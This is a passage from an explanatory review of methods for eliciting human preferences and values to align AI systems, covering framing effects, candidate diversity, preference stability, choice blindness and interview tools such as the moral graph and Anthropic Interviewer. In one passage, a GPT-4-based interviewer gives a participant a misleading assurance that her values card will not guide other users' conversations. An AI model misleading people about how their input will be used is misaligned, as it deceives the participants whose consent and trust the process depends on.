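In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. A third study asked 993 people which car they would prefer to allow on the road, and 89.9% chose one that considered only the situation, such as the number of lives at risk, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

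In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues responded that the new question had a framing problem of its own. The first two options in the original experiment contained the word "kill" and the third did not, they noted. An equally accurate third option would have been to kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much less appealing. They also noted that support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower on half the questions in the second study than in the first. The wording may explain much of that drop, but some of it may come from who answered, since the first study used samples resembling the American and British populations and the second used MTurk workers.

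Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had adjusted sliders after making their choices. Each slider let them favour one group or the other, or stop in the middle. Most of the strong preferences in the original results remained strong, including those for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and younger people over older. Where the original preference had been weak, as with gender and fitness, the most common slider position was equality. The only clear discrepancy was on social status, where visitors had favoured people of high status in their choices but favoured equal treatment on the sliders.

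The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled the final answers towards those choices. However, more than 99% of these visitors moved at least one slider, and the pattern was similar when looking only at the sliders people had moved. The evidence therefore supports Bigman and Gray more strongly on gender and status than on age. On age, most people chose equality when a sentence described it favourably, but not when it was the middle of a slider.

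A forced choice records which option people prefer, but not how strongly. If nearly everyone thinks gender should make no difference but would save women as a tie-breaker, nearly everyone will choose women. The Bradley-Terry formula would turn the 87.7% into a reward difference of about 2 points, whether those people preferred saving women strongly or only as a tie-breaker. A reward model fitted to such choices would learn to favour women, even if nearly all the people who made them thought gender should make no difference. Letting annotators mark two responses as equally good would help, but only if the developer used those ties in training.

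### When every candidate gives a similar answer

Annotators in preference tasks choose among AI-written responses. If none of them expresses what an annotator wants, the choice shows only which of the available responses they like best. Before building Meta's Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues studied this problem by comparing the answers people wanted with the answers models normally gave.

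The researchers focused on two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values (religion, family and authority) to secular-rational values (reason and social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy). The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with a wedding toast, and used Meta's Llama model to generate candidate responses. For each prompt, they selected one response from each end of a value dimension and one balanced response, and added Llama's default answer. About 70% of the prompts used one of these two dimensions, and the rest concerned individualism or gender roles.

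YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose one of four responses to each. The researchers scored secular-rational or self-expression choices as 1, balanced choices as 0.5 and traditional or survival choices as 0, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. People varied widely within every country, but the countries' distributions looked similar.

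The team next gave the prompts to 21 language models. An AI judge, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared each answer with the balanced response. In English, almost every model's average fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The models' answers matched only 41% of human preferences, which Zhang and colleagues calculated as the share of people who scored at or above the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The lean toward secular-rational and self-expression values was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

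The main analysis left out every choice of Llama's default answer, so the 41% doesn't show that the other 59% disliked the models' answers. Americans picked the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, so that side had two of the four options. When the default choices were included, preferences shifted towards self-expression, but many people in each country still leaned towards survival values, and preferences remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational.

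Excluding the default answers also left few choices per person. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, a typical participant saw about seven on each, and a typical American had about three left. Someone choosing at random would often get a high or low average from three choices, so part of the variation between people could be due to chance. The models' averages covered all the prompts, so they would vary less by chance.

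The finding about candidate sets does not depend on these human scores. Developers usually generate candidates independently, by running the same model several times with some randomness in word choice. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. If a model has a 4% chance of giving a traditional answer each time, four independent attempts will include at least one about 15% of the time. More randomness in word choice did not reliably produce more variety in values.

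Zhang and colleagues recommend negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask a single model to write four responses together and to make them represent diverse values. When a procrastinating user asked GPT-4o for a chat, it agreed in every independent answer and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote the answers together, it suggested planning the task in one and working for just five minutes in another, and in a third it said that slowing down could be worthwhile.

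This request, which did not name either value dimension, raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. Many sets still lacked at least one of the two.

The researchers also tested whether models could learn a preference from the different candidate sets. For prompts from Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset, an AI judge chose the candidate closest to a given value, as an annotator with that preference might. The researchers then trained Llama models on these choices, and the judge compared the new answers with the originals. A model that had learned nothing would win about 50% of comparisons.

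When the judge favoured traditional values, a small model trained with a stage of direct preference optimization won 49% of comparisons after learning from one model's independent candidate responses. It won 56% with PRISM's original candidates, which came from 21 models, and 81% with negatively correlated candidates from one model. Other training methods also did better with negatively correlated candidates in most cases. The clearest failure was in training the small model only by showing it examples of survival-oriented choices. It then won just 43% of comparisons, even with negatively correlated candidates.

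These experiments give stronger evidence of the problem than of the solution. Two dimensions are enough to show that ordinary candidate sets can miss important differences, but not that the new method captures values in general, as the researchers acknowledge. On answers that people had labelled, the judge was 80% to 91% accurate in the survey part of the study, and 86% and 78% accurate on the two dimensions in the training part. Because the same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, the experiment shows that models could learn the judge's idea of traditional values, which may differ from that of people who hold them.

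Varied candidates can also change what annotators are judging. When four answers express similar values, people may choose the clearest one. When the values differ, annotators may have to choose between clarity and the values they prefer, and their choice alone doesn't show which mattered more. In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing, which helps with this problem. They could also still choose Llama's default answer, which was one of the four candidates at the start of each conversation.

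### When a framing effect is an error

Whether a framing effect counts as an error depends on what the developer is trying to measure. Kern and colleagues describe two possibilities. If each tweet has one correct label, differences caused by the layout are noise. If the labels from every layout are equally valid, the researcher's choice of layout changes the concept the model learns.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of error in a label: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and temporary conditions such as tiredness. It also allows for tasks in which the true answer differs between annotators, as it may for hate speech. Two people can then disagree without either being wrong, but this doesn't explain a difference between random halves of the same population. If people call fewer tweets hateful because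 the question came second and they were tired, the difference is an error even if each person has their own idea of hate speech.

Some frames give people a reason to answer differently. The question about American reporters in Russia raised reciprocity, a relevant consideration that people may not have thought of themselves. The 73% who then favoured admitting communist reporters may have given a better-considered answer than the 36% who did so without the reminder. By contrast, the disease programmes have the same consequences under both descriptions, so someone who accepts this has little reason to choose differently. The change from "forbid" to "not allow" in the question about speeches is harder to classify, since "forbid" may suggest a new law, while "not allow" may suggest only withholding permission.

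One way to tell these cases apart is to show people both versions and ask whether they want to change either answer. Someone who sees that the two descriptions are equivalent and revises an answer has treated the difference between their answers as a mistake. Someone who keeps both answers and can explain why has probably understood the versions as different questions. This method costs more than a split-ballot experiment, and people may make their answers match to appear consistent.

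Adding an equal-treatment option is a different kind of change, because it gives people a new answer. Developers can decide which options to offer by considering what the system is able to do. A self-driving car can ignore a pedestrian's gender, so a survey about how to program it should offer that choice. A chatbot can write a response that differs from all the candidates shown to annotators, which is a reason to let them reject every candidate or describe what they would prefer.

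When several wordings are reasonable, a developer can assign each one to a random part of the sample. Kern and colleagues recommend this kind of variation for labelling tasks. Reiter and colleagues add that if everyone answers the same version, comparisons between groups may be safer than overall percentages, provided that the wording has the same effect on each group. If support for a proposed rule stays above 70% under every wording, the developer does not need to decide which wording is best. If support ranges from 45% to 60% across wordings, the wording determines whether the rule has a majority, and the developer has to justify the choice of wording separately.

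## Whether people have stable preferences to report

Careful wording and a full set of options help only if people have preferences to report. Someone who has never wondered how blunt a chatbot should be will still pick one of two replies when a task requires it. Social scientists disagree about what such an answer reflects, and their accounts predict different results when researchers repeat the question.

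### Three accounts of an unstable answer

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly correlated with their own later answers to the same questions. He inferred that many had no opinion. An answer given without an opinion is called a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues, who review this research, note that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Well-informed people also do this on questions they have not considered before.

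If non-attitudes produce random answers, people without an opinion should repeat their answer to a yes-or-no question half the time when asked again. Suppose 60% of people have firm opinions and 40% answer at random. Half of the second group, or 20% of the whole sample, will change their answer. The share of people who change is therefore only half the share who had no opinion.

John Zaller, another political scientist, argued in 1992 that people usually hold several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind at the time. Someone asked whether chatbots should give medical advice might think one day of a relative who couldn't get an appointment, and another day of a dangerous mistake. If asked many times, this person will sometimes change their answer but will lean one way overall.

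Asking people the same question twice can't always distinguish these two accounts. If everyone gives their favoured answer 89% of the time, two answers from the same person will differ about 20% of the time, as in the example with random answers. Asking ten times would distinguish them. On Converse's account, most people would give the same answer every time and the rest would split their answers about evenly. On Zaller's, nearly everyone would give their favoured answer about nine times out of ten.

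The psychologist Paul Slovic described constructed preferences, which people form while answering from whatever considerations come to mind, including some prompted by how the researcher asks. In experiments Slovic published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, people chose one gamble over another but then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. A constructed preference can look stable when a researcher repeats a question in the same form, because the same cues lead to the same answer. When the form changes, many people's answers may shift in the same direction, which random answering would not produce.

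### Inconsistent ratings in two AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to ratings of AI responses and prompts. They sort annotations into four types and recommend a different treatment for each. The examples below come from the PRISM dataset, in which people rated chatbot replies on a scale of 1 to 100.

| Type | What the answer reflects | Example, with one person's scores | Recommended treatment |
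|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the task required an answer | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Whatever stood out at the time | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A badly designed task, or confusion about it | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
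| Genuine preference | The person's values or tastes, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a statement about insurrection: 63, 85 | Use it in training |

The team also used the *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Prolific workers rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were deliberately borderline. In both datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

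The PluriHarms figure counts many sensible answers as inconsistent. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In one of these four, for example, one prompt was about how a school records grades, and the other was about what personal details it keeps about its students. In 106 of the 240 cases, the annotator gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, as the researchers expected.

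The three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent are a better test. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons for these pairs, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points. In one pair, both prompts asked how to raise a nuclear reactor's power while defeating its safety systems, and one annotator scored them 100 and 0. The average scores were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording affected the group. Another pair asked in two ways how security researchers look for weaknesses in an app. About as many annotators gave these two prompts very different scores, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the individual differences almost cancelled out.

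The reactor pair fits Slovic's account if the prompts really are equivalent, a judgment made by one researcher. The prompt with the higher average mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other mentioned maximizing power output, which can sound like an ordinary engineering goal. The third "equivalent" pair was two different but harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Three pairs are enough to show that large differences occur, but not how often they would occur across other prompts.

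To study the causes of inconsistency in PRISM, the team narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which one person had rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The two scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These proportions can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the team selected the 44 pairs for having inconsistent scores. The researchers also classified the pairs themselves, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. By that test, a large change in the score for a greeting is a non-attitude almost by definition, and they classified all 18 pairs with generic content that way. Only four of the 44 pairs involved ethical or political content, and the researchers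 classified none of them as non-attitudes. The analysis gives developers a reason to ignore ratings of greetings, but it is weak evidence that people lack views on contested values.

PRISM's design may also explain some of the differences. Kirk and colleagues first showed participants responses from up to four models together and had them rate each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses at each turn. Someone might reasonably rate a greeting 100 when it appears beside three worse replies and 50 when it appears beside a better one. Identical replies from one model may also have appeared side by side, and the matching ignored earlier turns in the conversation. If the rival replies explain the difference, ranking the replies within each turn would remove the apparent inconsistency.

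Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, compared with 20% for all pairs combined, but the 56% is poor evidence that the typical annotator contradicts themselves. The two figures seem to come from different sets of pairs. In an appendix, the same similarity threshold produces 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 55% of them are inconsistent. That is about 31 pairs per person, although participants typically had only six conversations each. Many of these pairs are probably alternative replies to the same prompt, which people were supposed to score differently.

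The paper's main claims about the effects of inconsistency concern harm ratings in PluriHarms. For each annotator, the researchers divided the variation in ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings, and called the result an inconsistency ratio. The half of annotators with higher ratios rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than the other half. The researchers concluded that inconsistency biases harm ratings downwards and is not just random noise.

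But the prompts within a theme were different requests, not repetitions of one request. An annotator who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm and 20 to every prompt about finance will have a ratio close to 0. An annotator who gives 20 to mild requests and 90 to dangerous ones on both subjects will have a ratio close to 1, even if they would give the same scores again. People therefore score worse on this measure if they judge the request and not just its subject. People who treat a whole subject as dangerous may also give higher scores overall, which could produce the 13-point gap without any unstable preferences.

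The team then simulated groups of five annotators and recorded whether the majority rated each prompt above 50. The paper reports that removing high-inconsistency annotators flips 18.6% of these majority labels. In its appendix, however, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11. These add up to 28 labels, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% may be the sum of the two results. Choosing half the annotators at random would also flip some labels on borderline prompts, and the paper does not report how many.

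### Asking the same moral question many times

Repeating the same question is a more direct test. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and whether anyone depended on them. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their features to make the repeated comparisons harder to recognize.

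The results cover the 19 and 52 people who completed at least half of the comparisons. On easy comparisons, where more than 99% of all choices favoured the same patient, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the four comparisons that clearly divided participants, people departed from their usual choice 10% to 14% of the time, although the paper's abstract says 10% to 18%. Two answers from the same person conflict more often than these figures suggest, because someone who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time will give different answers 24% of the time when asked the same question twice.

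The second study can also help distinguish Converse's account from Zaller's, because people saw each repeated comparison up to 20 times. Someone answering at random 20 times would usually give their more common answer less than 70% of the time. Only eight or nine people did so on each divisive comparison, while between 15 and 23 never changed their answer. The rest fell in between. A minority may have had no preference, but many behaved as if they leaned toward one option without always choosing it.

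People were also less consistent when the two patients had similar priority scores. Boerstler and colleagues calculated these scores by using all of a person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature. The number of features on which the patients differed mattered much less. In one easy comparison, the patients differed on all five features, but people still made their usual choice 99% of the time.

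The researchers then fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, only slightly more than the 74% or so for models of different people. Much of the disagreement between models of the same person came from estimating that person's rules from so few choices, since even models fitted to a simulated person who perfectly followed fixed rules agreed only 88% of the time.

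A larger study from the same research group, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), supports the main result. Of the 1,410 people who began, it analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the repeated comparisons, and was lowest where nearly all the features favoured one patient. Those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left.

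Keswani and colleagues also found that some people came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. These people might have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers would be a better guide. Or they might have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour the later answers. Choices alone don't show which happened, and the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

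The team trained a separate model to predict each participant's choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted than for people for whom neither shifted. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict a choice the person would not reliably repeat. The participants in both kidney studies were members of the public with no stake in the outcome, and doctors or patients might have been either more or less consistent than they were.

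### What swapped choices show

Another test is whether people notice when someone misreports their choice. Psychologists call the failure to notice "choice blindness." Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied this test to AI feedback with 50 Prolific workers. Each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. After 10 of these choices, a new page showed the chosen response and asked the worker to explain the choice. Four of the 10 pages instead showed the rejected response, under a heading stating that the worker had selected it. Workers pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

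This is not an error rate for preference data, because an ordinary annotation system records the original click and does not swap the responses afterwards. Wu's page also showed only one response, while many annotation systems keep both visible. Wu separately tested how mislabelled choices affect a reward model, but the swaps in the human study did not mislabel anything.

Some participants may have noticed a swap without objecting. Nine people reported no swaps during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. In 69 of the 200 cases, the participant's explanation matched the response they had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In another 42, it matched the swapped response, and 71 explanations were too vague to match to either. AI models sorted the explanations, with some manual checking, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But the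 69 matches and the 18 explicit objections together suggest that people retained some trace of their original choice in over 40% of cases.

An earlier experiment shows that people can fail to notice that their choice has been swapped and still have a fairly stable preference. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants detected at most a third of the swaps, even counting those who said only afterwards that something had seemed strange. When they chose again later in the session, they repeated 93% of their choices for the pairs that the researchers had not manipulated.

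After a swap, people repeated their original choice only 57% of the time, and many preferred the face they had been led to believe they had chosen. A second experiment tested whether they preferred that face because they had looked at it for longer. When participants spent extra time looking at a face they knew they had rejected, they repeated 78% of their original choices, compared with about 62% after a swap. Johansson and colleagues concluded that believing they had chosen a face made people like it more.

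These results suggest that people can choose consistently without being strongly attached to a choice. They also give developers reason to be cautious about explanations collected after an annotation. In about a fifth of Wu's swapped cases, people cited details of the response in front of them to justify a choice they had not made. People explaining a real choice may also be describing what is on the screen rather than why they chose it.

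### What unstable answers can still tell a developer

A person who chooses response A 75% of the time has a preference, though a weak one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such choices can be reasonable. The Bradley-Terry formula represents a 75% chance as a reward difference of 1.1. It also predicts the main pattern in the kidney studies, since choices should be stable when one option scores much higher and unstable when the scores are close. This kind of instability is consistent with the standard model of preferences.

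Developers often collect only one answer from each annotator. If 100 people each favour A 75% of the time, about 75 will choose A and 25 will choose B. The result looks the same if 75 people always prefer A and 25 always prefer B. A model that gives each response a single score for everyone can treat the two cases alike, but a developer who wants to personalize responses would be wrong to conclude in the first case that 25 people prefer B.

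With enough repeated answers, a more elaborate statistical model could estimate each annotator's reliability and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues object that this would still treat missing preferences and constructed preferences as different degrees of noise. An answer with no preference behind it contains no information about values, while a constructed preference shows something about how a person responds to a particular framing. Their objection is strongest when wording shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. If annotators find one wording of a dangerous request more harmful than another, a reward model may learn to react to the wording, even with correct estimates of each annotator's noise.

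The kidney results don't fit well with the simpler explanation that people weren't paying attention. The researchers discarded sessions in which people failed an attention check, and the same participants were almost perfectly consistent on easy comparisons. On the three divisive comparisons in the second study, people also took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on one comparison. Carelessness is more plausible for some of the PRISM ratings, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the prompt. But Ghafouri's team found that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits did little to predict who was inconsistent. Screening out particular kinds of people is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

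Averaging over many annotators helps when people waver independently and at similar rates. Suppose 60% of people usually prefer patient A to patient B, and everyone departs from their usual choice 14% of the time. About 57% of choices will favour A, so A keeps a smaller majority. A can lose that majority if one side wavers more than the other. If 55% usually prefer A but choose B 20% of the time, while the other 45% choose A only 5% of the time, A will receive just 46% of choices, however many people answer.

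Some people may change their answers because they are indifferent. They could follow the same principles every time and still pick different patients when those principles don't clearly favour one. Boerstler and colleagues suggest modelling indifference explicitly, since the choice matters greatly to the patients even when the person making it has no preference.

A developer who discarded every unstable answer would have cleaner data but would lose many close decisions. Boerstler and colleagues point out that these decisions reveal the most about how a person trades one consideration against another. If nearly everyone gives the kidney to a patient who would live longer, has waited longer and has more dependants, their choices do not show which of those advantages matters most.

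## What interviews can show about values

Choices alone often leave a person's reasons unclear, as they did in the kidney studies. An interviewer can ask about those reasons and, unlike a fixed questionnaire, follow up when an answer is vague. But psychologists and sociologists have disagreed for decades about what the answers are evidence of.

### The dispute over what people say

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't tell what caused their own choices. In one of their experiments, shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the one on the far right and only 12% chose the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

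Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by thinking of a plausible reason, much as an outside observer would. The explanation is correct only when the plausible reason happens to be the real one. They accepted that people know some private facts, such as what they are paying attention to. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon added in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately while doing a task than long afterwards.

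In their 2014 article "Talk Is Cheap", the sociologists Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan argued that researchers too often treat what people say as evidence of what they do. In a classic example from the 1930s, Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to the same businesses, and over 90% of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple, but the answers were clearly useless for predicting how the businesses would treat Chinese guests. For questions about behaviour, Jerolmack and Khan preferred field observation.

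Michèle Lamont and Ann Swidler replied that interviewers are often trying to learn something else, such as how people understand themselves, what they find meaningful and what they admire. Lamont had earlier interviewed professional men in France and the United States about the kinds of people they looked up to or down on. Their answers showed the standards these men used to judge others, which someone watching them at work might never hear, although the answers could not show how the men treated their colleagues.

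### Which kind of evidence a developer needs

A developer deciding how an AI should act often needs to know people's ideals more than to predict their behaviour. Suppose a father says a good adviser should let teenagers make their own mistakes, but he constantly overrules his own daughter. His behaviour doesn't show that he wants a chatbot to overrule her too, because he may think he falls short of his own standard. If so, the standard is the better guide for the chatbot.

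Behaviour matters more than what people say when a developer wants to know how people will use a product or how it will affect them. People may say they want a chatbot to point out their mistakes, then give higher ratings to one that flatters them. Both the statement and the ratings may be accurate, so the developer cannot choose between them by measuring better and has to decide whether a considered ideal should count for more than an immediate reaction.

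Nisbett and Wilson's objection matters most when a developer uses annotators' explanations to interpret preference data. Wu's swapped choices already gave reason to be cautious about doing this.

Stated ideals are often vague. Nearly everyone favours honesty, but that doesn't settle whether a chatbot should volunteer a grim prognosis to a patient who hasn't asked for one. An interview method for AI therefore has to turn abstract words into guidance specific enough to use in a reply.

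### How the moral graph works

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents a method for this purpose, designed at the Meaning Alignment Institute with support from an OpenAI programme on public input. The paper defines a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and that matter to them beyond their practical use. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend will check that it is open for purely practical reasons, but if they also look for a place that allows an intimate conversation, that reflects something they value.

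Each participant first picks a difficult message that a chatbot might receive. The 2024 trial offered three, in which a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a 10-year-old who refuses to do homework, and a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The participant then says what the chatbot should consider in its response.

An interviewer based on GPT-4 then asks what the participant pays attention to in similar choices. People often begin with a rule or a slogan, such as "abortion is murder". The interviewer may ask what good thing the rule protects, when the participant last lived by it, or what someone they admire would notice in that situation. The interviewer turns the answers into a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to, and the participant can ask for changes. According to one card from the homework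 case, about igniting curiosity, the chatbot should look for signs of genuine interest and for chances to guide someone towards their passions.

Many people express nearly the same value, so software merges cards that would direct attention to the same things. GPT-4 then writes short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If a majority agrees, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context in which it applies. In the homework case, participants agreed that a person who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity became wiser when the issue was motivation.

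The values and arrows form the moral graph. The researchers find the best values for a context using PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. An arrow counts for more when it comes from a value that ranks highly. If participants consider A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the judgment about A and B also raises D's rank. A simple count of votes for each value would lose this information.

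### The moral graph's results and weaknesses

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. The final moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, where the arrows led back to their starting point. About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process. The researchers also ran two exercises, with 300 people in each, on Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The moral graph scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant to its legitimacy.

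These mostly measure whether people liked the process, not whether the cards describe their values. The paper also describes one result in two ways. In the main text, 89% of participants agreed that their value had a fair position in the graph. In an appendix, the same figure is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. Someone could easily think their value's position was fair without preferring the winner.

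The researchers hoped to use the graph to identify expertise without anyone choosing the experts. They used a prompt to find 60 conversations in which a participant said she had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in this group, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more judgments came in, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. It appeared in only about 13 of the 60 conversations (22%), and the group expressed 20 different values. The result is encouraging, but one example doesn't show that the method generally finds the people who know most.

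Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect its stories, and that a convincing story might sway participants' judgments about wisdom. They had GPT-4 write stories that made each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A good test would give half the participants a story in which someone moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other half an equally persuasive story in which someone moves from curiosity to discipline. If majorities approved both, the arrow would depend on which story GPT-4 wrote. The arrows also rest on few judgments. Each of 500 people made three, so the 100 arrows average at most 15 judgments each.

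A transcript in the paper's appendix shows how the interview can change a person's message. A Christian woman first said the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. The interviewer asked about her own life, and she described a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. The conversation produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which said ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

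She approved of this only for Christians, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The interviewer told her that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users. When she still objected, it asked whether the card was right for her own interactions with ChatGPT. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the interviewer thanked her for submitting her value. The assurance was misleading, because the exercise was meant to guide a model that other people would use.

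Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as a success because it got past an ideological statement to what the woman attends to in her own life. They argue that many conflicts between values are illusory and disappear once people stop repeating slogans. That is plausible for someone who picked up a slogan without much thought. But this woman had a definite view about how a chatbot should treat other religions, and she repeated it three times. The method produced common ground partly by leaving that view out. A developer may have good reasons to reject her view, but should then record it as rejected rather than count her as agreeing.

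Nisbett and Wilson's argument also applies here, since the method defines values by what people attend to when they choose. People may know what they are attending to as they choose, but the interviewer asks about choices they made years ago or might make in future. The cards may describe how people would like to choose rather than how they do. That would be a serious flaw in a theory of decision-making, but a smaller one in a guide for a chatbot.

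### Anthropic Interviewer

Anthropic (2025) built a more general tool, Anthropic Interviewer, in which Claude interviews each person by text for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. Claude drafts the questions beforehand from a research goal, and human researchers edit the plan. After the interviews, researchers use Claude and another automated tool to find themes in the transcripts and count how often each occurs.

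Anthropic tested it on 1,250 professionals from crowdwork platforms, all of whom had another main job. They included 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. Of the participants, 97.6% rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, and about 97% gave a similar rating to how well the conversation had captured their thoughts. Anthropic published the transcripts, so other researchers can check its interpretations.

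The pilot also allowed a rough comparison between what people say and what they do. In the interviews, 65% of people said they mainly worked with AI on tasks, and 35% said they mainly had it do tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, the split was nearly even, at 47% and 49%. Anthropic lists several possible explanations, including differences between the two groups of users and inaccurate self-reports. The interview figures are also shares of people, while the figures from the records are shares of tasks. Someone who works with AI on 55% of their tasks and hands over the other 45% would be correct to say that they mainly work with it.

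The interviews with creative workers fit Lamont and Swidler's account better. All 125 said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many also described moments when AI had made the creative decisions. One artist estimated the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas. The difference between what these people wanted and what happened is useful to a developer because it suggests that they might want a tool that leaves more of the decisions to them.

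In December 2025, Anthropic invited users of its Claude.ai website to take part in a much larger study. Over one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries completed interviews in 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, describes the results. The interviewer asked what people would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had already taken a step towards that vision, and how AI might develop in ways that go against the vision or their values.

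Claude put each person's main hope into one category. The largest was doing better work (18.8%), followed by personal transformation (13.7%), help with managing life (13.5%) and more free time (11.1%). About 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted. The most common worries were unreliable answers (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). People could have several worries but only one main hope, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

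### Who answered, and how Anthropic asked

The participants were active Claude users who accepted an invitation to talk about AI, so Meng's warning about large self-selected samples applies. In a separate survey, Anthropic found that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. People who distrust these companies are probably less likely to use Claude or to confide in it for research. The number of countries also makes the sample look more balanced than it was, because nearly half of the participants were in North America or Western Europe.

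The interviewer asked about hopes before concerns and connected the two by asking what would go against the person's vision. This may have helped produce one of the study's main findings, that people's hopes and fears are closely linked. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely to worry about becoming dependent on it.

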